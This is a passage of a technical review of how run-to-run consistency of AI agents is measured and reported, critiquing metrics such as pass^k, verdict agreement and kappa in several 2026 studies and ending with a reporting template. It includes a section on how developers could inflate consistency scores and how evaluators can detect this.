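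Gemini's score of 0.42 needs a different correction because it covers only submitted patches, and Gemini submitted nothing in 30% of its attempts. Counting each missing patch as different from all others would probably lower its score to the level of GPT-5 and Llama 4, or below.

### Wrong patches that recur

On many tasks, a model submitted a patch on all five attempts and every patch failed. Mehta calls this silent semantic failure, because nothing about the attempts looks unusual until someone runs the tests. It happened on 33 of the 50 tasks for Llama 4, 19 for GPT-5, seven for Claude and four for Gemini. Getting the same result on five attempts, whether failure or success, doesn't prove that a model will always get that result.

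The paper describes the five wrong patches as "nearly identical" and concludes that the agent repeats the same misreading. It supports this by comparing them with patches for different tasks, which is too low a baseline. Two patches for the same bug will often edit the same file, whatever their quality. A better comparison is with all of a model's patches for the same task, assuming that the paper used the same measure of text similarity for both:

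| Model | Tasks with five wrong patches | Similarity of those patches | Similarity over all tasks | Patches for different tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 7 | 0.18 | 0.13 | 0.01 |
| GPT-5 | 19 | 0.27 | 0.29 | 0.01 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4 | 0.39 | 0.42 | 0.01 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 33 | 0.26 | 0.31 | 0.01 |

For three of the four models, the recurring wrong patches were slightly less alike than usual. For Llama 4, the other 17 tasks must have averaged about 0.41.

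Patches with different text may still share the same misreading, as one example suggests. In the astronomy library Astropy, adding a certain kind of array to a table silently converted the array to another type, and the correct fix was to remove the conversion. On all five attempts, Claude instead added a warning and kept the old behavior. GPT-5 made the same mistake. To find out how common this is, an evaluator could run the failed patches and check whether they fail the same tests with the same output.

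Different models often failed on the same tasks. The reported overlap between GPT-5 and Llama 4 implies that Llama 4 also failed silently on 17 of the 19 tasks where GPT-5 did. Chance alone would produce an overlap of about 12 or 13, because Llama 4 failed silently on two thirds of the tasks. On eight tasks, all four models failed every attempt.

### How the choice of tools affects consistency

An agent's tools can change how consistent it is. In *The Devil Is in the Interface*, Xu, Saghir and colleagues (2026) gave three models six sets of tools with similar capabilities and had them make ten attempts at each of 65 bug reports. They measured pass^k, the distance between patches (1 minus CodeBLEU similarity), and the distance between the sets of files that the agent read (1 minus Jaccard similarity).

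With one set, called BashOnly, the agent could only type shell commands. Another, called Atomic, added simple tools for searching, viewing and editing files. Atomic was the only set that raised pass^k for all three models. Xu and colleagues then repeated this comparison with 30 attempts for the two open models:

| Model and attempts per task | pass^5, BashOnly | pass^5, Atomic | pass^9, BashOnly | pass^9, Atomic |
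|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Coder-30B, 10 | 0.046 | 0.106 | 0.020 | 0.094 |
| Qwen3Coder-30B, 30 | 0.044 | 0.111 | 0.027 | 0.087 |
| Kimi K2.5, 10 | 0.290 | 0.304 | 0.266 | 0.280 |
| Kimi K2.5, 30 | 0.303 | 0.318 | 0.284 | 0.300 |

The paper's headline figure, an improvement of up to 4.7 times, is the ratio of Qwen's pass^9 score with Atomic to its score with BashOnly, using ten attempts per task. With 30 attempts, the ratio falls to 3.2. Ten attempts are few for estimating pass^9, because a task solved on all ten scores 1, a task solved on nine scores 0.1, and any other task scores 0. The published scores imply that Qwen solved one task on all ten attempts with BashOnly and six with Atomic. The improvement is probably real, but it depends on a few tasks.

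More attempts make the estimate for each task more precise, but they don't make the 65 tasks more representative. Kimi's gain of about 0.015 equals one task out of 65, and it could disappear with a different selection of tasks. It is some reassurance that Atomic helped or made no difference in every category on 72 further tasks with five attempts each.

Qwen may have improved because it made fewer mistakes with Atomic. Edits that broke the code fell from an average of 1.64 to 0.19 per attempt, and malformed commands fell from 0.96 to 0.01. Qwen's patches also became much more alike, probably because fewer of them contained accidental damage.

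The paths agents take and the patches they write can vary separately. A tool that let agents search the code in plain language increased the variation in which files they read for all three models, by about 20% for Qwen and Kimi. The CodeBLEU distance between patches changed much less. Xu and colleagues write that attempts "converge to similar final patches", but their figure shows only the change from BashOnly, so it supports the weaker claim that the patches did not become much more varied. The check with 30 attempts covered pass^k but not the CodeBLEU distance.

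### The same verdict from different actions

*Same Patient, Different Order* (Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues, 2026) compared the actions of agents that work with medical records. An order here is a request to the record system, for example to prescribe a drug, make a referral or record a blood pressure. Two small open models made five attempts at each of 50 tasks, at temperatures of 0.05 and 0.7.

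The largest differences came from Llama 3.1 8B at a temperature of 0.7. It issued an order in at least one attempt on 43 tasks, and on all 43 its orders differed between attempts. On 26 of them, it issued no order in some attempts. On 28, the orders it issued differed in clinical content such as a code, a recorded value or a dose. For one magnesium task, it prescribed a gram of medication in one attempt and only recorded an observation in another.

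On 22 of the 43 tasks, all five attempts failed despite these differences. Across both models and temperatures, there were 38 cases in which the attempts differed but all received the same verdict. All five attempts failed in 36 of these cases. In the other two, all five passed and differed only in the label attached to an identical procedure code. An agent can therefore fail in a different way each time without any change in its score. The results include no case of an agent succeeding every time while taking materially different actions, and Bellibatlu and colleagues acknowledge that finding one would take stronger models.

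These counts depend on which orders are treated as the same. The researchers ignored timestamps and labels when comparing clinical content. If they had included labels, Llama's orders at the lower temperature would have differed on ten of 21 tasks instead of none. They also report the share of pairs of attempts whose orders differ, which was 0.78 for Llama at a temperature of 0.7. This share doesn't tend to rise with the number of attempts.

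The benchmark checks that a request is in a readable format and returns a success message to the agent without carrying out the order, so there are no end states to compare. Bellibatlu and colleagues therefore sent the same referral request to the real record server at two addresses that the agents had used. The server created the referral at one address and returned an error at the other.

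## Comparing systems and reporting the results

Comparing the consistency of two systems can mislead when their success rates differ. Suppose one system has a 90% chance of solving each task in a benchmark and another has a 10% chance. For either system, two attempts at the same task get the same verdict with probability 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82, so both have the same verdict agreement even though the first succeeds nine times as often.

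Systems with the same success rate can also differ widely in verdict agreement. If a system always solves half the tasks and never solves the rest, its success rate is 50% and its verdict agreement is 1. If each attempt at every task independently has a 50% chance of success, the success rate is again 50%, but verdict agreement is only 0.5.

For a success rate s, the lowest possible verdict agreement in the long run is s² + (1−s)², which occurs when every task has the same chance of success. That minimum is 0.5 at a success rate of 50% and 0.82 at 90%, so a score of 0.82 is the worst possible for a system that succeeds 90% of the time but fairly good for one that succeeds half the time.

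### Two corrections for the success rate

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, propose a measure called outcome consistency. For each task, let p̂ be the share of attempts that passed. The variance of a pass-or-fail result is p̂(1−p̂), which reaches its maximum of 0.25 when p̂ is one half. The measure divides each task's variance by this maximum and subtracts the result from 1:

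outcome consistency = mean over tasks of [1 − p̂(1−p̂)/0.25] = mean over tasks of (2p̂ − 1)²

With many attempts per task, this measure equals twice the verdict agreement minus 1. It widens the range of scores but doesn't remove the effect of the success rate, so the systems with 90% and 10% success rates still tie at 0.64.

The paper's appendix describes something different, a variance divided by the largest one possible "at a given accuracy level". Taken literally, that means dividing the average variance within tasks by s(1−s). In the long run, the result equals Fleiss' kappa, a standard measure of agreement among several raters. Kappa compares verdict agreement with the agreement expected if the passes fell on tasks at random:

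κ = (verdict agreement − e) / (1 − e), where e = s² + (1−s)²

| System | Success rate | Verdict agreement | Outcome consistency | Kappa | pass^3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% chance on every task | 90% | 0.82 | 0.64 | 0 | 0.73 |
| 10% chance on every task | 10% | 0.82 | 0.64 | 0 | 0.001 |
| Half the tasks always, half never | 50% | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.50 |
| Coin toss on every task | 50% | 0.50 | 0 | 0 | 0.13 |

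Kappa has the opposite fault. It is 0 both for the system that succeeds 90% of the time on every task and for the coin toss, although most users would find the first far more dependable. Kappa measures how much the result of one attempt at a task helps predict the next, beyond what the overall success rate predicts. If all tasks are equally hard for a system, the result of one attempt doesn't improve that prediction.

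Kappa also depends on which tasks are in the benchmark. The first system succeeds 90% of the time. If an evaluator doubles the size of the benchmark by adding impossible tasks, the system's success rate halves to 45% and its kappa rises from 0 to 0.82, even though the system hasn't changed. If every attempt passes, kappa is undefined because the formula divides by zero.

Outcome consistency can also be too high when there are few attempts. With five per task, the coin-toss system would have an average score of 0.20 instead of 0, because the observed rates scatter around one half. Calculating verdict agreement from pairs of attempts, then doubling it and subtracting 1, avoids this bias. An earlier version of the paper divided each task's variance by that task's own p̂(1−p̂). The two nearly cancel, so with five attempts a task would have scored 1 if the results were unanimous and −0.25 for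 any split. Rabanser and colleagues have since acknowledged a mistake in that calculation.

Neither correction makes it safe to leave out the success rate. Together, the success rate and pass^3 distinguish all four systems, and both are easier to explain than kappa.

### Capability and reliability in agents

Outcome consistency is one of twelve measures that Rabanser and colleagues group under consistency, robustness, predictability and safety. Three others concern consistency:

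- Distributional trajectory consistency compares how often an agent uses each type of action. It is 1 minus the average Jensen–Shannon divergence between attempts, the same calculation that structural entropy applies to syntax.
- Sequential trajectory consistency is the edit similarity between sequences of actions.
- Resource consistency is exp(−v), where v is the average coefficient of variation of cost, time and other resources. If the standard deviation is half the mean, the score is 0.61.

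Distributional and sequential scores can differ a lot. If one attempt searches, reads, edits and tests, and another reads, searches, edits and tests, their distributional score is 1 but their sequential score is 0.5.

Robustness is the success rate under changed conditions divided by the ordinary success rate, capped at 1. The changes are rewordings, simulated tool failures, and altered data formats. The predictability measures check whether an agent's stated confidence matches its results. The safety measures cover rule violations and the severity of harm.

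The study tested 15 models, with five runs per task, on two agent benchmarks, GAIA and the airline part of τ-bench. GAIA contributed 165 tasks that require web browsing and file handling. The researchers kept 26 of the τ-bench tasks because an earlier audit had found errors in the other 24. Over 24 months of model releases, accuracy rose much faster than overall reliability, which improved moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA. Agents chose similar types of action from run to run, but the order of those actions varied more. Calibration, the match between confidence and accuracy, improved noticeably.

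The outcome consistency formula may explain part of the slow progress. Rabanser and colleagues describe their measures as independent of accuracy, but a model whose chance of success on every task rose from 10% to 50% would drop from 0.64 to 0 on outcome consistency. It would return to 0.64 only when its chance of success reached 90%.

This could also explain why smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. The paper suggests that larger models can solve a task in more ways and so vary more. But a small model that fails the same tasks every time would also get a high consistency score. Similarly, Rabanser and colleagues expected consistency to be lowest on tasks of medium difficulty, but found that for most models it either rose or fell steadily as tasks became harder. A weak model that goes from occasional success to none as tasks become harder would become more consistent,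 while a strong model that goes from constant to occasional success would become less consistent. Comparing models with similar success rates on each group of tasks would show whether anything besides success rate affects consistency.

These objections don't apply to the robustness results, which come from a different formula. Models handled simulated tool failures well, but many were still sensitive to rewording. The study used only one agent design per benchmark. Neither benchmark tests code generation specifically, so the results are indirect evidence about programming.

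### Sixteen models on 100 programming problems

In *Accuracy, Stability, and Repeated-Run Reliability of Large Language Models*, Zhou, Choi and colleagues (2026) applied similar measures to code. They gave 16 models the 100 newest free problems on LeetCode, a programming practice site. Each model made five attempts at each problem with a detailed prompt and five with a shorter one, for a total of 16,000 attempts. All models ran at a temperature of 0.3 except o4-mini, which has no temperature setting.

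Every model's average success rate was higher than its pass^5, the share of problems it solved on all five attempts. The largest gap was 17.8 percentage points, for Gemini 2.5 Flash with the detailed prompt (53.8% against 36%). The smallest was 2.4 points, for Qwen-Turbo (34.4% against 32%), which solved few problems but almost always the same ones.

These gaps depend partly on the number of attempts. With more than five attempts, fewer problems would have counted as always solved, but the expected success rate would have stayed the same. The 17.8-point gap is therefore comparable only with gaps from other studies that use five attempts.

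The results table needs correcting before anyone reuses it. It lists GPT-4.1 as solving 47.5% of problems every time with the detailed prompt, which is impossible with 100 problems. All three figures in that row fit 99 problems, so one problem is probably missing. Solving 47 of 99 every time gives 47.5%, and 295 passes in 495 attempts give the reported success rate of 59.6%.

The paper defines average variance as the mean of p̂(1−p̂) multiplied by R/(R−1), where R is the number of runs. The printed variances seem to leave out this factor, which is 1.25 for five runs, and that would make them 20% too low. Apart from GPT-4.1's, all 31 variances in the table are multiples of 0.0008, as averages over 100 problems must be without the factor. With the factor, they would be multiples of 0.001, and most aren't. The omission doesn't change the ranking of the models, but it affects verdict agreement,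 which is calculated as 1 minus twice the corrected variance.

The table below does that calculation for four models with the detailed prompt.

| Model | Success rate | Solved on all five attempts | Verdict agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 86.2% | 75% | 0.92 | 0.65 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 53.8% | 36% | 0.82 | 0.65 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 52.8% | 43% | 0.92 | 0.83 |
| Qwen-Turbo | 34.4% | 32% | 0.98 | 0.95 |

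Qwen-Turbo has the lowest success rate of the four models but the highest score on both measures of agreement, so ranking them by consistency alone would put it first. Gemini 3.1 Pro has the same verdict agreement as Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the same kappa as Gemini 2.5 Flash, although it solved many more problems than either.

Zhou and colleagues give one example in which the success rate and pass^5, which counts only problems solved on all five attempts, rank two models differently. GPT-4.1 had a slightly higher success rate than GPT-4.1-mini (59.6% against 58.4%) but a lower pass^5. The difference in pass^5 was only two or three problems, and it disappeared with the shorter prompt. Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5 are a clearer example. With the detailed prompt, their success rates were within a percentage point of each other, but the number of problems solved on all five attempts was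 seven higher for Claude. With the shorter prompt, it was 14 higher.

Neither the prompt nor the type of model made a consistent difference. The four reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, had gaps no smaller than those of other models with similar success rates. With only four of them, though, the study could easily have missed an effect. The high pass^5 of o4-mini is also hard to compare with the others, because its settings are unknown and may allow less randomness.

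### Scores that change with the number of attempts

*SWE-InfraBench* calculates its success consistency from only the best and worst attempts. When every attempt either passes or fails, the score equals the share of tasks on which all attempts had the same result. Like other scores that require all attempts to agree, it tends to fall as attempts are added, so a team could improve its score by running fewer attempts. Verdict agreement averaged over pairs of attempts doesn't tend to fall this way.

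The benchmark also shows how much a single run can mislead. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved 34% of tasks in the headline result but averaged 28.8% over five runs. Its lead over Gemini 2.5 Pro was six points in the single run and 2.4 points over five. The table of repeated trials lists 34% as pass@1 and 28.8% as average correctness. The counting formula would give the same value for both, so the pass@1 column seems to use only one attempt per task.

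### How uncertain a score is

Five attempts at a task form ten pairs, but the pairs are not independent. Each attempt belongs to four of them, so one unusual program can lower four scores at once. An evaluator who treats every pair in a benchmark as independent will get a confidence interval that is too narrow.

Raj, Krishna and colleagues (2026), in *Consistency as a Testable Property*, instead treat the task as the unit of analysis. They average the pairwise scores within each task to get one score per task, then average the task scores. The standard error is the standard deviation of the task scores divided by the square root of the number of tasks.

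They also propose a test of whether an agent is perfectly consistent, which is less useful. Their similarity scores can't exceed 1, so an agent with a true average of 1 would never score lower, and a single disagreement disproves perfect consistency. Evaluators usually want to know whether a system is consistent enough for some purpose or more consistent than another system.

Repeated attempts at the same task are not extra tasks, either. Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, simulated 20 attempts at each of 20 tasks whose success probabilities ranged evenly from 0 to 1. The standard error of the average success rate was 0.073 when they treated tasks as the unit and 0.025 when they treated all 400 attempts as independent. The correct variance of the average is:

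(variance between tasks + average variance within tasks / attempts per task) / number of tasks

More attempts per task shrink only the second term. In this simulation, the expected standard error with 20 tasks is 0.112 with one attempt each and 0.068 with 20 attempts each. Even unlimited attempts couldn't bring it below 0.065. Spreading the same 400 attempts over 80 tasks, with five attempts each, would reduce it to 0.038. Once each task has enough attempts to measure consistency at all, money is usually better spent on more tasks than on more attempts per task.

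The formula gives the uncertainty about a wider population of similar tasks. Someone who cares only about the tasks in the benchmark can ignore the variance between tasks and make the estimate as precise as they like by running more attempts. But a team picking a model for future work needs the wider interval that includes this variance.

Resampling whole tasks, a form of the bootstrap, gives an interval for any of the measures in use here. To compare two systems:

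1. Run both on the same tasks and calculate each system's score for every task.
2. Draw as many tasks as the benchmark contains, with replacement, so that some appear more than once and others not at all. Use the same draw for both systems.
3. Average each system's scores over the drawn tasks and subtract one average from the other.
4. Repeat this several thousand times. The middle 95% of the differences is the interval.

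If some tasks are variants of one problem, as in the finite element study, it is better to draw whole problems.

Using the same tasks for both systems removes much of the noise, because a hard task lowers both scores. Milletarì and Kundu tested a Qwen model on about 100 tasks in each of five business areas, before and after further training. On the booking tasks, the success rate rose from 53.4% to 62.7%, with standard errors of 3.3 and 3.5 points. Treating the two results as unrelated samples would give the difference a standard error of 4.8 points, but the paper reports 1.1.

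The error of 1.1 points is probably too small for predicting the gain on new tasks. If each task had 20 runs, randomness between runs would produce an error that large by itself, so the figure seems to leave out how much the gain varied between tasks. 62 booking tasks improved and 24 got worse, so the gain did vary. The correct error is probably between 1.1 and 4.8 points.

The same comparison shows why a study of consistency needs more than one measure. The trained model's advantage was clear on single attempts, but over all five areas it was no longer statistically significant for pass@5, and it almost vanished for pass@20. Training mostly made the model succeed more often on tasks it could already solve sometimes.

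Small benchmarks usually miss small differences. Zhou and colleagues estimate that with 100 problems, a four-percentage-point difference in the share of problems always solved would reach statistical significance less than 20% of the time. Finding no significant difference in such a study therefore doesn't rule out a difference that users would notice.

### How a score can rise without better work

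Rabanser and colleagues warn that developers could optimize for reliability scores without fixing the underlying failures. Consistency scores are especially easy to raise this way, because a system becomes more consistent if it fails every attempt at tasks it used to solve only some of the time.

Suppose a system has a 90% chance of solving each task in the easier half of a set and a 40% chance of solving each task in the harder half. Its developer then makes it return the same placeholder program for every task in the harder half.

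| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 65% | 45% |
| Verdict agreement | 0.67 | 0.91 |
| Outcome consistency | 0.34 | 0.82 |
| Kappa | 0.27 | 0.82 |
| pass^3 | 0.40 | 0.36 |

All three measures of agreement rise sharply, and textual consistency would rise too. The success rate falls by 20 points, but pass^3 falls only slightly, because the system rarely solved the harder tasks three times in a row anyway. A report that gives only agreement and pass^3 would hide most of the decline. High agreement can also hide poor performance when nobody intends to deceive, as with the coding agent whose improvement score was 0.0 in every run.

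Other changes can raise a score in ways that are harder to notice:

| Change | Scores that rise | What exposes it |
|---|---|---|
| Lower the temperature only for the test | Text and output agreement | The settings, compared with what users get |
| Reuse cached responses | All agreement scores, often to 1 | Request logs and very short response times |
| Refuse hard tasks | Scores over completed attempts | The completion rate |
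| Make fewer attempts | Any score that requires unanimity | The number of attempts |
| Test on easy or ordinary inputs | Output agreement | The list of inputs |
| Add tasks that always pass or always fail | Verdict agreement and usually kappa | The number of tasks solved always, sometimes and never |

Testing at a low temperature is legitimate if users get the same setting. Rabanser and colleagues set the temperature to zero wherever they could, but acknowledge that this may overestimate the reliability of agents that need a higher temperature to perform well.

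An evaluator can check for caching by adding a unique comment to each prompt. This bypasses an exact-match cache, although the prompts are then no longer identical. If agreement falls much more than such a small change would normally cause, caching probably inflated the original agreement.

### A template for the report

Readers need enough detail to repeat the calculation and see which attempts it includes. The filled-in example below describes an invented evaluation of 40 tasks with five attempts each. The tasks are split into four groups, with identical results for every task in a group, so that the figures are easy to check. Each task in the third group matches the median task, with one truncated attempt and two correct programs from five attempts.

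| Number of tasks | Complete attempts | Passing attempts | Output agreement | Textual consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 5 | 5 | 1.00 | 0.60 |
| 8 | 5 | 4 | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| 8 | 4 | 2 | 0.43 | 0.20 |
| 4 | 5 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.40 |

The report would then look like this, with 95% intervals in brackets:

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| System | Model X, version 2.1, from its developer's own service, 5–6 October 2026 |
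| Settings | Temperature 1 and top-p 1 (the defaults), output limit of 8,000 tokens, no tools |
| Prompt | One wording per task, published with the results |
| Attempts | 5 per task in fresh sessions, response cache off, 3 requests retried after outages |
| Completion rate (code that parses) | 96% (93–99%) |
| Success rate, all attempts | 74% (63–85%) |
| pass^3 | 58% (44–72%) |
| Tasks solved always, sometimes, never | 20, 16, 4 |
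| Verdict agreement | 0.76 (0.66–0.86) |
| Output agreement on 50 inputs per task | 0.80 (0.72–0.87) |
| Textual consistency (edit similarity, whitespace tokens) | 0.48 (0.43–0.53) |
| Text baseline (another model's programs for the same tasks) | 0.30 |
| Incomplete attempts | Count as failures, and as disagreeing with every other attempt |
| Intervals | Mean ± 1.96 standard errors, with tasks as the unit |

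The intervals use the standard error so that a reader can check them by hand. Resampling tasks is better for rates close to 0% or 100%, where an interval based on the standard error can extend past the end of the scale.

With 40 tasks, the interval for pass^3 is 28 points wide, so this evaluation couldn't distinguish two systems that differ by only a few points. A comparison should therefore run both systems on the same tasks and report an interval for the difference between their scores, as well as one for each system.

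The line on tasks solved always, sometimes and never takes little space and prevents several misreadings. Here it shows that the verdict agreement of 0.76 includes four tasks on which the system failed every time. Output agreement on those tasks was only 0.50, so the failures weren't all the same. Publishing the saved programs and the results of every attempt is better, because other researchers can then apply their own formulas. These records would have made the errors in the table by Zhou and colleagues easy to resolve.

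### Separate scores or one composite

Combining the measures into a single number makes systems easier to rank, which a developer choosing between 15 models may want, but the weights are arbitrary and a gain on one measure can hide a loss on another. For the system that began returning placeholders, the average of success rate and verdict agreement rises from 0.66 to 0.68, although the system now solves far fewer tasks.

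Rabanser and colleagues combine their measures into an overall reliability score, but they leave safety out because averaging could hide rare, severe failures. The same reasoning applies to the measures in the template, because high textual consistency can't make up for a low success rate, and users have different needs. Someone who runs generated code unattended should look at pass^3 first, while a team that reviews every regenerated file may care most about textual consistency. Rabanser and colleagues also note that variety is an advantage in a brainstorming tool.

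Setting minimum requirements is a better way to decide. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that an organization could set thresholds for consistency and safety before it moves an agent from a trial into regular use. A team might require a completion rate of 95% and a pass^3 of 70% on its own tasks, then choose the cheapest system that meets both. The system in the example would meet the completion requirement but probably fail the pass^3 requirement, so the team would know to work on consistency.
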